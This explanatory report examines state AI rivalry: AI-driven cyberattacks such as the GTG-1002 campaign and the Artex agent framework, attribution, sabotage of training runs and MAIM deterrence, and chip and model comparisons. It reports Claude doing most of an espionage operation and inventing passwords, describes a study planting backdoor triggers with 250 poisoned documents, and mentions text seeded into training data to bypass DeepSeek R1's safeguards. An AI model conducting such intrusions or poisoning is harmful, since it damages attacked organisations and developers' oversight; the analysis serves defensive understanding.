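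Anthropic also had to correct the report, which first said that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected version says it made thousands of requests, often several per second. BNO News' *China-backed hackers used AI to launch one of the first autonomous cyberattacks* (2025) still carries the original figure. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sometimes invented passwords. The figure of 80 to 90 percent measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much of the skill it supplied. People chose the targets and decided when to go further, and such decisions can matter more than a large number of scans.

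Artex, a free tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 for authorised security testing, has since made this kind of automation available to anyone. The user sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps using whichever company's model the user has connected. Microsoft reported in November that criminals and Chinese and North Korean state groups were using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). The engineer has withdrawn the original and denied any part in the attacks, but copies still circulate.

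The New York Times report of 4 December concerned three systems: an unclassified platform on which the CIA and other agencies analyse open-source intelligence, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, and systems at the Department of Agriculture. American officials told the newspaper they were increasingly confident that China-affiliated hackers were responsible, according to India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool*. Investigators had not established whether the hackers had reached sensitive information or had mostly probed the networks. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, said Beijing opposed spreading disinformation for political purposes and using cybersecurity to smear China.

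Official statements confirm that AI tools have been used against federal agencies, but the link between these particular breaches and China comes from unnamed officials. On 30 November, CISA confirmed that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools, some at federal agencies, but it named no agency or country, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the FBI's alert of 13 November did not link Artex to the breaches or blame China for them.

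Figures on these campaigns often mix targets with victims. After an attack on the backup service of ConnectWise, an American IT company, the FBI said that the compromise had enabled access to more than 2,250 customer systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. Microsoft, which investigated the attack, said that the hackers had tried to sign in to that many systems but mostly failed, according to Singh's *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (2026). Huntress, a security firm, confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 and later found more than 300. The number of victims is uncertain, but it may be much closer to Huntress's count than to the FBI's.

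### Do AI tools turn amateurs into state-level attackers?

Anthropic thinks small groups with limited resources may soon carry out attacks that once required a state. A professional opportunist, rated OC2 on RAND's scale of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5), could then operate like a crime syndicate (OC3) or a state team (OC4).

iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that South Korean police have arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations that yielded about 8.2 million records, and that the suspects relied mostly on the AI hacking tool Artex. Attacks on that scale would once have suggested a larger gang. The FBI says Artex lets people with minimal technical expertise run several complicated operations at once.

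Attacks have also become faster. Microsoft described one case in which an AI agent went from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a cloud vault in five minutes.

Artex does not contain new methods of attack. Microsoft and CISA both say that such tools use established techniques against familiar weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the hackers made more than 151,000 automated attempts to guess passwords, all of which failed. They got in with credentials stolen from ConnectWise, and nobody has publicly explained how they obtained them. If a skilled human stole the credentials, the AI's contribution was to use them quickly. *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices*, the security firm Arete's account of a different campaign, likewise concluded that AI added scale but did not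 replace technical skill.

RAND's classes of attacker differ in their resources, and AI agents mainly supply the equivalent of more people and more time. They don't give a gang access to a telephone company's cables, immunity from arrest or a recruiter who can befriend an engineer. Officials have also warned that AI is getting better at finding unknown software flaws (zero-days), and that could erode the advantage states get from their supply of them. OC2 attackers with good AI tools may therefore match OC3 in volume and speed fairly soon, while the gap between OC3 and OC4 closes much less evenly.

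Whether attacking more targets helps depends on what the attacker wants. CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda, its name for a Chinese espionage group, had used Artex against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine, a success rate of around 4 or 5 percent if the counts are complete. A criminal who will rob anyone can profit at that rate, but it isn't enough for an intelligence service that wants one particular developer's weights, unless the same tools also help it search a single target more thoroughly.

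Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers used to be scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, whereas AI agents can search any organisation's old code and forgotten websites. If he is right, the change will affect the leading laboratories less than their small suppliers, whose obscurity used to protect them. A state or a gang could then reach a laboratory through such a supplier.

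Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that current agent tools "trade stealth for speed", which makes them easier to detect, but warns that later versions may be built for stealth. In the invented case of the developer that lost 40 gigabytes over eleven nights, the transfer seems too slow for an agent tool on its default settings, although a patient human attacker might have used one to get in.

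### How investigators attribute an operation

Investigators usually attribute an attack in steps, tracing it from a machine to the people operating it, then to their employer, and then to a government. Each step needs its own evidence, so investigators can be nearly certain that one group attacked ten companies and still not know who pays it.

Technical evidence includes the internet addresses an intruder connects from, the servers they rent and the software they leave behind. Anthropic cited digital infrastructure and other clues when it attributed GTG-1002 to China. This evidence is useful for linking intrusions, because people reuse servers and code. It is less reliable for identifying the country responsible, partly because anyone can copy a program.

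Behavioural evidence, such as an intruder's choice of targets, can help identify who is responsible. Vapor Panda's targets included foreign ministries on several continents and American semiconductor companies, which fits an intelligence service better than a ransom gang. Working hours, holidays and typing habits can also help identify intruders.

Investigators usually need human evidence to connect a group to whoever pays it. This evidence comes from informants, intercepted conversations, leaked documents, company records and arrests. When Anthropic traced distillation to Moonshot AI in February, it said that details attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. A link to named people is harder to explain away than an address.

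The American case against a group called QTFY is an example of fuller attribution. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains behind the group's scanning and traffic-relay platforms. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the department identified the group's employer as Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology and said the company's clients included the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. This is still one government's account of a rival, and Beijing denies hacking. But because the department named the company and some of its clients, other investigators and journalists have specific claims to test, which they would not have if an unnamed official had only expressed confidence.

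Different organisations also divide the same activity into different groups. According to DomainTools' *Inside Salt Typhoon*, security firms believe that Salt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for hackers who entered American telephone networks, overlaps with groups that other firms call Ghost Emperor, FamousSparrow and Earth Estrie. Each firm sees different victims and names the cluster of evidence it finds, so several names may refer to one team, or one name may cover two teams.

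Apparent agreement between sources can also mislead, because one may be relying on another. ConnectWise's chief executive said that a group aligned with the Chinese state had attacked his company, but he based this partly on Microsoft's analysis. Huntress observed the intrusions directly, which helps confirm what happened but doesn't by itself show who did it.

AI weakens several of these clues. The New York Times' sources initially treated the use of Artex as one sign of Chinese involvement in the CIA breach, according to TechRadar's *Hackers breach CIA system in possible ARTEX cyberattack and leak unclassified data*. That clue loses value as the tool spreads, and by early November researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet. When AI agents work around the clock, investigators can't match the timing of their activity to office hours in Beijing or Moscow.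 The agents' habits may also come from the software rather than the people running it, so two unconnected groups can look alike.

The choice of model isn't a reliable clue to an attacker's identity either. The FBI found that most of the attackers' Artex installations it analysed used Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek's, because they were cheap and capable and had few safeguards against this use. A gang outside China could choose these models for the same reasons as a Chinese contractor.

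Attackers who run an open model on their own machines also keep their instructions hidden from the model's developer. Anthropic could describe GTG-1002's methods because the hackers had typed their instructions into its product. In July 2026 AI agents mapped 21 Taiwanese government systems and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that investigated, could not determine which model the agents used. Lee argues that such attacks are harder to trace because China's AI companies don't report misuse of their models.

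Even proving that an attacker used AI can depend on luck. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes a case as unusual because the intruder left his development tools on a device the firm could examine. Published counts of AI-assisted attacks therefore probably miss careful attackers, and may wrongly include those who only wrote a fast script.

China's government makes similar accusations against the United States. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of hacking the centre that keeps China's official time, and said it had irrefutable evidence. That accusation needs the same support as the FBI's: the traces that connect the machines, the reasons for naming an organisation, and a way for others to check. Donald Trump told Fox News shortly before meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, "We spy on China; they spy on us," and added that he thought the Americans were better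 at it.

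## Why might a state sabotage AI development instead of copying it?

Stealing a rival's model can narrow the rival's lead but doesn't slow its progress. Sabotage does, though the saboteur gains no model. As a made-up example, suppose a state is 12 months behind. If it has plenty of chips, stolen training methods might bring it six months closer. With few chips, the same theft might bring it only one month closer, while wrecking the rival's current training run might delay the rival by four months. By this reasoning, sabotage suits Russia better than China, because Russia has fewer chips.

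A state may also turn to sabotage because it thinks copying would take too long. If its leaders believe a rival is three months from building AI that could disable their nuclear forces, stolen plans that take a year to use won't reassure them.

Sabotage has drawbacks that theft doesn't. An intelligence service that has been secretly reading a developer's notes will probably lose that access once something breaks and the developer investigates. The United States also has several leading developers, so slowing one may just let another take the lead. Any Chinese company that distils American models also depends on those models continuing to improve.

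Nobody has publicly documented a state sabotaging the training of a frontier model. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a careful saboteur might escape notice, but states may also have had little motive so far. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider such attacks unlikely at current capability levels, because they see no urgent race between the United States and China to build human-level AI and because weapons development doesn't yet depend on AI. They expect states to attempt sabotage if that changes.

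### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper on AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, argues that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. It calls this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

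The argument is that a state that builds superintelligence could dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, or endanger everyone else if it loses control, so rivals have reason to stop the project either way. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the prediction that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. If rivals can see such a project in time and disable it, a state that knows this has little reason to start one.

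The paper describes a series of increasingly drastic measures: spying, covert tampering with training, open cyberattacks on cooling or power, missile strikes on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar series that also includes attacks on chip supply chains, and says that a regime of threatened sabotage may arise by default.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney reads the paper as a forecast that countries will forcibly prevent rivals from racing to superintelligence. That forecast could be right even if the hope of peace is misplaced, because states might sabotage each other's projects for years without persuading anyone to stop building.

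### Could a rival see the project in time?

Deterrence works best when both sides know which act will bring a response. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* lists a clear red line, a nuclear attack, as the first thing that makes mutual assured destruction work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with little human involvement and so improve very quickly. But a laboratory can approach that point gradually. If AI does a tenth of the research this year, a quarter next year and half the year after, a rival has no obvious moment to strike. Thomas Schelling, an economist and a founder of deterrence theory, illustrated the same kind of problem with a child who is told to stay out of the water, puts his feet in, and then wades a little deeper each time.

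A satellite can photograph a data centre and its power supply, but it can't show whether the chips inside are running existing models for customers or training a new one. A rival needs hacked messages or a source on the staff to find that out. MAIM therefore depends partly on AI developers having poor security. A developer that reached SL5, RAND's highest security level, might make its rivals more nervous, because they would have to guess what it was doing.

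Some critics accept the use of force in principle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in 2023 for an international moratorium on frontier AI that its members would enforce by airstrike if necessary. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) explains that this proposal assumes outsiders can monitor for some level of progress and that stopping a project at that level prevents smarter-than-human AI. MAIM relies on much the same assumption. That level must come late enough for a government to take the danger seriously but early enough for an attack to work, and there may be no such level.

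Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's remedies include telling rivals in advance which acts would bring which responses, and opening data centres to some form of inspection. Inspection would help a great deal, but governments willing to let foreign inspectors into their data centres would already have agreed to much of what an arms control treaty requires.

Hendrycks and Khoja also respond to the objection that governments may not foresee the threat. The prediction that no superpower would remain passive is plausible for a government that already expects superintelligence. It applies less well to one that doesn't, and China's published targets suggest that its government is thinking mostly about spreading AI through factories and public services.

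### Sabotage through software

The best-documented case of a state sabotaging a rival's technology with software is Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010. It infected the industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, made the centrifuges spin at damaging speeds and showed the operators normal readings. Journalists have attributed it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted responsibility. Iran acknowledged problems with a limited number of centrifuges. Inspectors' reports suggest that Iran took about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges out of service around the end of 2009. Iran replaced them and continued enriching uranium. Estimates of the delay range from months to a couple of years.

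An AI training run can be vulnerable to sabotage because thousands of chips have to work in sync for weeks or months, and a subtle fault may look like an ordinary malfunction. But developers regularly save copies of a model during training. If someone corrupts a run and the engineers notice three weeks later, they can return to the last copy saved before the corruption, losing three weeks of training plus the time spent investigating. To cause a longer delay, the saboteur has to stay undetected for longer or sabotage the run again.

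A saboteur also has to change something. In the hypothetical case of the developer that lost 40 gigabytes, the outgoing transfer suggests theft, but an intruder who can read training code may also be able to alter it.

Stuxnet is a poor model for deterrence because it worked while Iran didn't know about it, and a government can't be deterred by a weapon it doesn't know about. If the attacker describes the weapon convincingly enough to frighten the other side, engineers there will know roughly what to look for. Covert software is therefore better for delaying a project that has begun than for persuading a government not to start one.

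### Corrupted training data

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from public websites that anyone can edit or add to. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish between using poisoned data for model sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and for model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker, such as writing insecure code whenever a particular phrase appears.

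Anthropic researchers and others found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The backdoor made the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. For the largest model, the documents made up about 0.00016 percent of the training text. The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models grew, even though the larger models were trained on more text.

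This would worry a defender more than it would help a state trying to stop a rival's project. The largest model tested was far smaller than today's frontier models. The researchers also put the documents into the training data themselves, while a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The backdoor left the model working normally until someone used the phrase. To make a model worse at everything, an attacker would probably need much more poisoned data, and Banerjee and Aarne accept that ordinary performance tests would detect such damage fairly easily.

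Subversion is harder to detect and may be more tempting, but it serves a different purpose, because the attacker needs the rival to finish the model and use it in banks, ministries or the armed forces. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone and in the open, planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek then used to train R1, and that the text later let users bypass the model's safeguards.

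### Power and cooling

A data centre needs constant power and cooling, but the equipment that provides them usually holds few secrets. An intruder who spends months in a cooling controller is therefore more likely to be planning disruption than theft. In February 2024 American agencies reasoned this way about Volt Typhoon, a group they said worked for the Chinese state. They said it was hiding in the networks of energy, water and communications operators so that it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied this and blamed a criminal gang.

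The power event of 22 July 2026 in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, was an accident. At 7:56 a.m., a conductor on a 230-kilovolt line pulled loose from its fitting. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts, according to preliminary findings by Dominion, the local utility, published with Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026). Protective equipment cut off the line within a twentieth of a second, then switched it back on several times, as designed, and cut it off again each time.

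Data centres across the area responded by switching to their own backup power. According to PJM, which runs the regional grid, the first wave removed 2,970 megawatts of demand. This raised the voltage, which caused the loss of another 1,099 megawatts of demand. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, slightly less than the sum of the two waves and nearly 4 percent of demand on its system at the time. The grid's frequency rose from its normal 60 hertz to 60.092. Operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, the data centres returned within half an hour, and there was no blackout.

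The accident shows that many separately owned buildings can act together without any coordination when their equipment has similar settings. The problem is also growing, since similar events in July 2024 and February 2025 each moved only about 1,500 megawatts. Feith, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the event was not a cyberattack but had demonstrated "the physics an attacker would study". He fears that a state with remote access to enough batteries and power controls could move demand on purpose and destabilise a much larger grid.

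Feith's argument goes well beyond what happened in Virginia. An attacker would need access to equipment in many places, or a way to disturb the grid that triggered the data centres' own protection. The attacker would then have to overcome operators who handled the Virginia event in minutes. Feith cites the Chinese manufacturer Deye as evidence that remote control is possible. In 2024, Deye disabled inverters (devices that convert solar or battery power for the grid) abroad during a commercial dispute. This shows that a manufacturer can disable equipment remotely, but not that Beijing has asked one to do so. Feith recommends, among other things, removing Chinese technology from American power and data systems, and the case for that doesn't depend on the Virginia accident.

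The event is even weaker evidence about sabotaging AI. The data centres disconnected from the grid but switched to backup supplies and kept their power. POWER, a trade magazine, described the switch as a clean success from inside the building. To stop a training run, an attacker would also have to disable the backup supply or keep the grid down until the fuel ran out. The published figures don't show how many of the computers were training AI models.

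The underlying weakness will last for some time. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, and PJM each sent proposals to the federal energy regulator in November. PJM had said in August that the first set of NERC standards would not specify how much disturbance a data centre must tolerate before it disconnects, and that rules on this should follow in 2027.

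### Physical attack in the 2026 Iran war

Iranian drones hit data centres in the first days of the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (March 2026) reported that drones directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and that another drone landed close enough to damage a facility in Bahrain. In a statement quoted in The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*, Amazon confirmed structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

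In an early report, AP called the disruption localised and limited, because Amazon spreads its services over several sites and customers could move their work elsewhere. But the data centres in both countries were still offline in mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Two days later, Tangermann (2026) reported in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* that some customers had permanently lost data.

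A larger claim from July remains unproven. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain, and state-linked media announced that cruise missiles had destroyed it, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). A government at war has good reason to exaggerate its successes. The site was offline in September, but that doesn't prove the claim, because it had already been damaged in March.

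The March strikes are good evidence that a state can put a data centre out of action for months with fairly cheap weapons. As AP points out, the guards and fences around data centres are meant to stop intruders, not missiles. But the AWS sites were ordinary cloud facilities, smaller than the largest AI data centres, and nothing in these reports suggests that Iran wanted to slow anyone's AI research. Iran was also already at war, so its willingness to hit Amazon is weak evidence of whether China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres in peacetime to stop a training run.

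A frontier developer might suffer more than a cloud customer did, because it can't easily rent another hundred thousand advanced chips in one place. But its model's weights fit on a small number of drives, so if it has stored a copy elsewhere, it would keep its most valuable product even after a missile destroyed the computers.

### Would the threat deter anyone?

A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat of sabotage would have to be. Let *B* be what a state would gain from a successful project, *C* what it would lose from a failed one, and *s* the probability that rivals stop the project in time. The expected value of starting is

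(1 − *s*)*B* − *sC*,

which is negative only when *s* is greater than *B* ÷ (*B* + *C*). If success is worth four times what failure costs, rivals have to succeed more than 80 percent of the time. They also have to notice the project, be willing to attack, and attack effectively. If each of these has an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, *s* is only about 51 percent. Even 90 percent for each gives about 73 percent.

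These figures are invented, but the formula shows a difficulty in MAIM. Rivals are supposed to attack because superintelligence would be so valuable, but the more valuable it is, the more certain sabotage has to be before it deters anyone from pursuing it. Sabotage can be less certain if leaders fear what failure might bring, such as a nuclear war or an AI that escapes their control. If they consider failure as bad as success is good, a 50 percent chance of being stopped is enough to deter them.

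The measures most likely to stop a project are also the hardest to threaten believably. A missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, and its leaders might feel obliged to retaliate with a strike of their own. A cyberattack is less likely to start a war but may only delay the work, as happened at Natanz. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope governments could choose the mildest measure that works. But in a crisis, the government under attack might not know how far its opponent intended to escalate.

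The target state might not know that it was under attack. Dominion published a preliminary explanation two weeks after the Virginia accident and planned to finish its formal investigation in September. If nearly 4,000 megawatts of data-centre load had dropped off the American grid during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials would have had to decide within hours whether the cause was a bolt or a foreign government.

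Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, the ability to retaliate even after the worst attack an enemy can make. MAIM meets this condition fairly well, because a country that loses its data centres still has its missiles and hackers and can destroy the attacker's data centres in return. But a state that is far behind in AI has less to lose if both sides' data centres are destroyed, and might welcome that outcome. If a state is moving its computers underground, or is about to, its rivals may also be tempted to strike while they still can.

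The RAND paper *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) assesses the proposal and calls it unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja have since replied to this charge. They argue more broadly that states would be tempted to sabotage with or without a doctrine, so it is better to have stabilising measures in place. This is a reasonable answer to people who find the threats distasteful, but it doesn't make sabotage any more likely to succeed.

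Two of the three RAND critics have proposed alternatives. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks. They draw on the Cold War, when both superpowers put missiles in submarines and hardened silos so that neither could gain much by striking first.

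Protecting AI projects against sabotage conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which requires every dangerous project to remain easy to disable. A government that protects its own laboratories makes an attack on them less tempting, but it also deprives a rival of the means to stop a project it fears. If the rival believes that a decisive lead is close, it may not accept that loss, and the government's restraint, if the rival can verify it, becomes more important than the laboratories' physical security.

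## How far along is a rival state's AI?

A government deciding whether to tolerate, copy or sabotage a rival's AI project needs to know how advanced the project is. Analysts measure the country's engineering talent, chips, models and military use of AI separately, because it may have excellent engineers but too few chips, or good models that its army hardly uses.

| Part | Open sources | Usual error |
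|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company accounts, factory capacity, teardowns, prosecutions | Counting pieces of silicon, or chips of different speeds, as equal finished chips |
| Power | National statistics, grid filings, satellite photographs | Assuming that all of a country's electricity is available for AI |
| Talent | Authors' affiliations on papers, company headcounts | Generalising from a few famous returnees |
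| Models | Independent tests, downloadable weights, technical papers | Relying on benchmarks that the developer chose |
| Military and intelligence use | Procurement notices, exercises, military journals, hackers' traces | Treating a purchase or demonstration as a working system |

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans tend to mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole country. An analyst in Beijing could make the same kind of mistake by counting American data centres that companies have announced but not built.

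### Chips

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a chip from 2022) with the same computing power on paper. It puts Huawei's output at 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's at 23 million. Measured this way, Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, or 6 percent using the high end of Epoch's range for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia.

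Epoch based its figure on the supply of memory. AI chips work best with high-bandwidth memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch estimated how many chips each supply of memory could support in 2026: 750,000 with slower memory, 430,000 with foreign memory that Chinese firms had stockpiled or smuggled, 240,000 with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and 80,000 with further smuggled supplies. The total of 1.5 million matches a press report of Huawei's plans. But Epoch expects the stockpile to run out this year, so projecting the growth from 800,000 to 1.5 million forward would probably overestimate the number for 2027.

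An estimate based on silicon alone is much higher. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, calculated that Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. Each Ascend 950 needs two dies plus memory, so dies could pile up unused if memory runs short.

Annual production also differs from the stock of chips a country can use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up domestic chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Its estimate is 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Readers making their own estimate can start with Epoch AI's *AI chips*, an open database that draws on financial reports and company disclosures.

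A change in American policy could increase China's total computing power faster than its own chip production could. The Council on Foreign Relations, in an article in favour of strict export controls, calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

### Smuggled and rented chips

Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence. The Chinese government objects to the US export controls on these chips and accuses the United States of stretching the definition of national security to hold China back.

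Prosecutions provide some of the missing detail. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling. The US Department of Justice says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025) reports that $50 million in wire transfers from China paid for the scheme.

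The court papers also make it possible to estimate the number of chips. The Wire China found that a company called Fortune Global had wired Hao Global $1.5 million on 15 January 2025. Two days later Hsu paid the same sum to Lenovo as a deposit on a $55.6 million order for 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. The average price was therefore

$55,600,000 ÷ 2,400 ≈ $23,000 per chip,

and at that price $160 million buys about 6,900 chips. This is equal to about 5 percent of the CNAS median for 2024. The calculation assumes that Hsu's other orders cost the same, and it includes chips that never reached China.

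The same investigation led to charges against two other businessmen. Prosecutors accuse them of conspiring with employees of a Hong Kong logistics company and a Chinese AI company, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025). Such cases reveal prices, middlemen and routes, but not how many other smugglers were not caught. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or more investigators.

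Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, often in Southeast Asia, which a count of hardware inside China misses. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict the practice. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia will make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, which could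 give outside analysts a useful new source.

### What a given number of chips can train

The amount of computing in a training run is the number of chips, multiplied by each chip's maximum speed, the share of that speed the software achieves (the utilisation), and the time in seconds. As an illustration, suppose a state laboratory has 20,000 chips that can each do 8×10¹⁴ operations a second, about four-fifths of an H100's speed. It runs them at 35 percent utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds:

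20,000 × (8×10¹⁴) × 0.35 × 7,776,000 ≈ 4.4×10²⁵ operations.

If the analyst is unsure of the number of chips by a factor of two, the answer is uncertain by the same factor.

| Chips | Operations | Nearest comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.2×10²⁵ | About as much as OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) |
| 20,000 | 4.4×10²⁵ | Slightly more than Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) |
| 40,000 | 8.7×10²⁵ | About a sixth of xAI's Grok 4 (2025) |

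Meta published the figure for Llama, 3.8×10²⁵. Outsiders estimated the others, at about 2×10²⁵ for GPT-4 and 5×10²⁶ for Grok 4. Whether the laboratory could match Llama depends heavily on how many chips it has, which is uncertain. Even 40,000 chips would be far too few to match Grok 4 in 90 days.

Utilisation is also uncertain, and 35 percent may be too high for Chinese hardware. Epoch reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. The total falls to 1.2×10²⁵ with 10,000 chips at 20 percent utilisation and rises to 1.1×10²⁶, nine times as much, with 40,000 chips at 45 percent.

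Even an exact figure for training computation would not show how good a model is. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10²⁴ operations, less than a sixth of the GPT-4 estimate. V3 was still the better model, because methods had improved in the meantime. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimates that from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that rate still holds, misjudging the number of chips by a factor of two matters about as much as misjudging how advanced a laboratory's methods are by eight months.

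### Power, talent and data

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of it and that no amount of electricity replaces missing chips. Cheap power helps China run less efficient chips in larger numbers. Huawei already links 384 Ascend chips in one system, while Nvidia links 72 of its faster chips. Electricity could therefore become a bigger advantage if the chip shortage eases. Counting only Chinese-made memory for Huawei, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028.

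Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025, according to a study cited in Qian's 2026 essay. People who think China is winning the contest for talent often mention researchers who returned to China, such as Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot AI. Qian also notes that DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, though DeepSeek itself has shown that headcount is a poor guide to quality.

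Qian is similarly sceptical that surveillance gives China a data advantage. Chinese makes up only about 1.1 percent of web content, so laboratories in both countries start by training on much the same data, most of it from the Western internet. Later stages of training use specialised data, and she considers China's industry for producing it much less mature than America's. Her essay disputes the claim that China is a reason not to slow American AI, so she has looked hardest for evidence on one side, but the figures she cites are still directly relevant to the common claims.

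### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models for the American government. Its parent agency, NIST, lists assessing the AI of "adversary" countries among CAISI's tasks, so the center's findings are one rival's account of another. But CAISI publishes its methods. Anyone can download the Chinese models to repeat the public tests, whereas an analyst in Beijing can't download the leading American models. CAISI (2026) reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) in July.

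In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models only on hacking tasks. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, and its *Open-weight models* page also reports a separate index for hacking.

| Published in 2026 | Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
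| May | Epoch AI | Best open models with best closed models, since January | 4 months on average |
| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
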